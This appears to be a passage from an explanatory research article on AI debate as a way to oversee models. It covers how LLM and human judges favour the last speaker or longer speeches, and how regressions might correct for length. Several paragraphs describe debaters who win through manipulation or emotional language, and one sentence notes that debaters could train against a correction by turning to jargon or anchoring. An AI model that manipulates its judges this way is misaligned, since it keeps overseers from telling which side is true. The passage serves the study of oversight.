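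Speaking last can also be an advantage. In *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and He (2024) studied written debates between people on debate.org, where an audience voted for the winner. The last speaker won 67.5% of the time. To test whether LLM judges also preferred the last speaker, the researchers sampled debates so that the last speaker had won half of them. GPT-3.5 still chose the last speaker in about 64% of these, and GPT-4 also tended to favor the last speaker. In the plain debates of the Brown study, the six newer LLM judges chose the last speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, although people reading the same debates preferred the first.

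Speaking last is an advantage because nobody can answer the final speech. Khan and colleagues removed this advantage by having both debaters write each round at the same time, without seeing the other's speech until the next round. The order of the speeches on the page could still affect the verdict, so they had the LLM judge read every transcript twice, with the sides swapped. GPT-3.5 Turbo often changed its verdict after the swap, while people showed little preference for either position. When debaters take turns, each speech answers the one before it, so the experimenter has to run the whole debate again in the other order rather than just swap the text.

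### Adjusting the verdicts afterwards

A researcher could also let debaters write freely and correct the verdicts with a regression. Because the right answers are known, the regression can include the truth as well as the length:

$$P(\text{judge picks A}) = \sigma(\alpha + \tau T + \gamma z)$$

Here *T* is 1 if A is defending the right answer and −1 if B is, *z* is the difference in length, and α is the advantage of speaking first. The coefficient τ, which cannot be estimated from arena data, measures how strongly the judge responds to the truth when the speeches are equally long.

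Debate researchers fit regressions to verdicts, but often for purposes other than adjusting for length or style. Liu and colleagues used theirs to measure the effect of the manipulations, not to correct verdicts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge debates about COVID-19, which raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. One of their regressions, on sessions with a lone consultant, controls for the judge's politics and experience with language models. These are traits of the judge, so controlling for them doesn't remove any advantage of a longer speech.

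Another option is to sort the results by length. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked models to rank the arguments in a debate by strength, then compared the rankings with a formal score based on which arguments support or attack each other. With a simple prompt, the correlation was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.11 for the second-longest quarter and 0.24 for the longest. When the prompt included worked examples of the reasoning, the correlation was between 0.63 and 0.69 in every quarter. Sanayei and colleagues call the pattern with the simple prompt a length bias, but it shows only that the models ranked longer arguments less accurately, not whether they tended to rank them too high or too low.

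Work on human debates has mostly tried to predict the winner. Liu, Liu and He cite earlier models that predicted the audience's choice about 79% and 80% of the time, using the structure of the arguments or how each round attacks the one before. Such models learn what audiences reward, which may include style. They can't separate deserved wins from undeserved ones, because most of these debates have no known right answer.

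### What a correction could recover

Removing the effect of length can make a judge more accurate if the judge has some sense of which side is right. Suppose a judge who gives probabilities would be right 70% of the time if speeches were equally long. If lengths instead vary at random and shift the judge's log-odds about as much as differences in argument strength do, and both effects follow a bell curve, the judge will be right only about 64% of the time. Subtracting the effect of length will restore the 70%.

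Adjusting for length can restore almost no accuracy if a judge would be right only 52% of the time at equal length, and the human judges in the detective study were close to that. They were right in 51.4% of the plain debates and 51.5% of the manipulated ones. Average accuracy barely changed because the manipulations helped both sides about equally. By the published counts, judges chose the manipulating side about 60% of the time when it accused the culprit and 57% when it accused the innocent suspect. Even someone who knew which side had used a manipulation could infer the right answer from these verdicts only about 52% of the time.

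The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulating side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges, but the two groups were about equally accurate, at 52% and 51%. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Still, these results are what one would expect if discounting manipulation removes the advantage it gives without adding to judges' knowledge of the case.

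A correction for style would look very effective in Agarwal and Khanna's experiment. Only the false side received instructions to be emotional, so a judge who always chose the less emotional answer would score close to 100%. That score would not show that the correction works in other debates. When two copies of a model debate with the same instructions and the same reward for winning, both have reason to use emotional language, so it should be a much weaker sign of who is wrong.

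Length may still carry some information about the truth. The honest side may have more genuine evidence to quote, or the dishonest side may need more words to explain awkward facts away. Researchers can find out by predicting the right answer from the verdict and the difference in length:

$$P(\text{A is right}) = \sigma(aV + bz)$$

where *V* is 1 if the judge picked A and −1 otherwise. If *b* is negative, the judge gives too much credit to long speeches and a correction will help. If *b* is positive, longer speeches deserve more credit than they get, and the usual adjustment would make the verdicts worse.

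The estimate of how length relates to truth would apply only to debates like the ones used to fit it. People want to use debate for questions whose answers nobody knows, where that relation may be different. It may also change once debaters train against the correction, since they can turn to jargon or anchoring instead. A word limit makes the estimate unnecessary, though debaters can still turn to other tricks.

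Adjusting for presentation cannot supply evidence that a debater left out. Khan and colleagues read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the most common cause was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it had chosen poor quotes.
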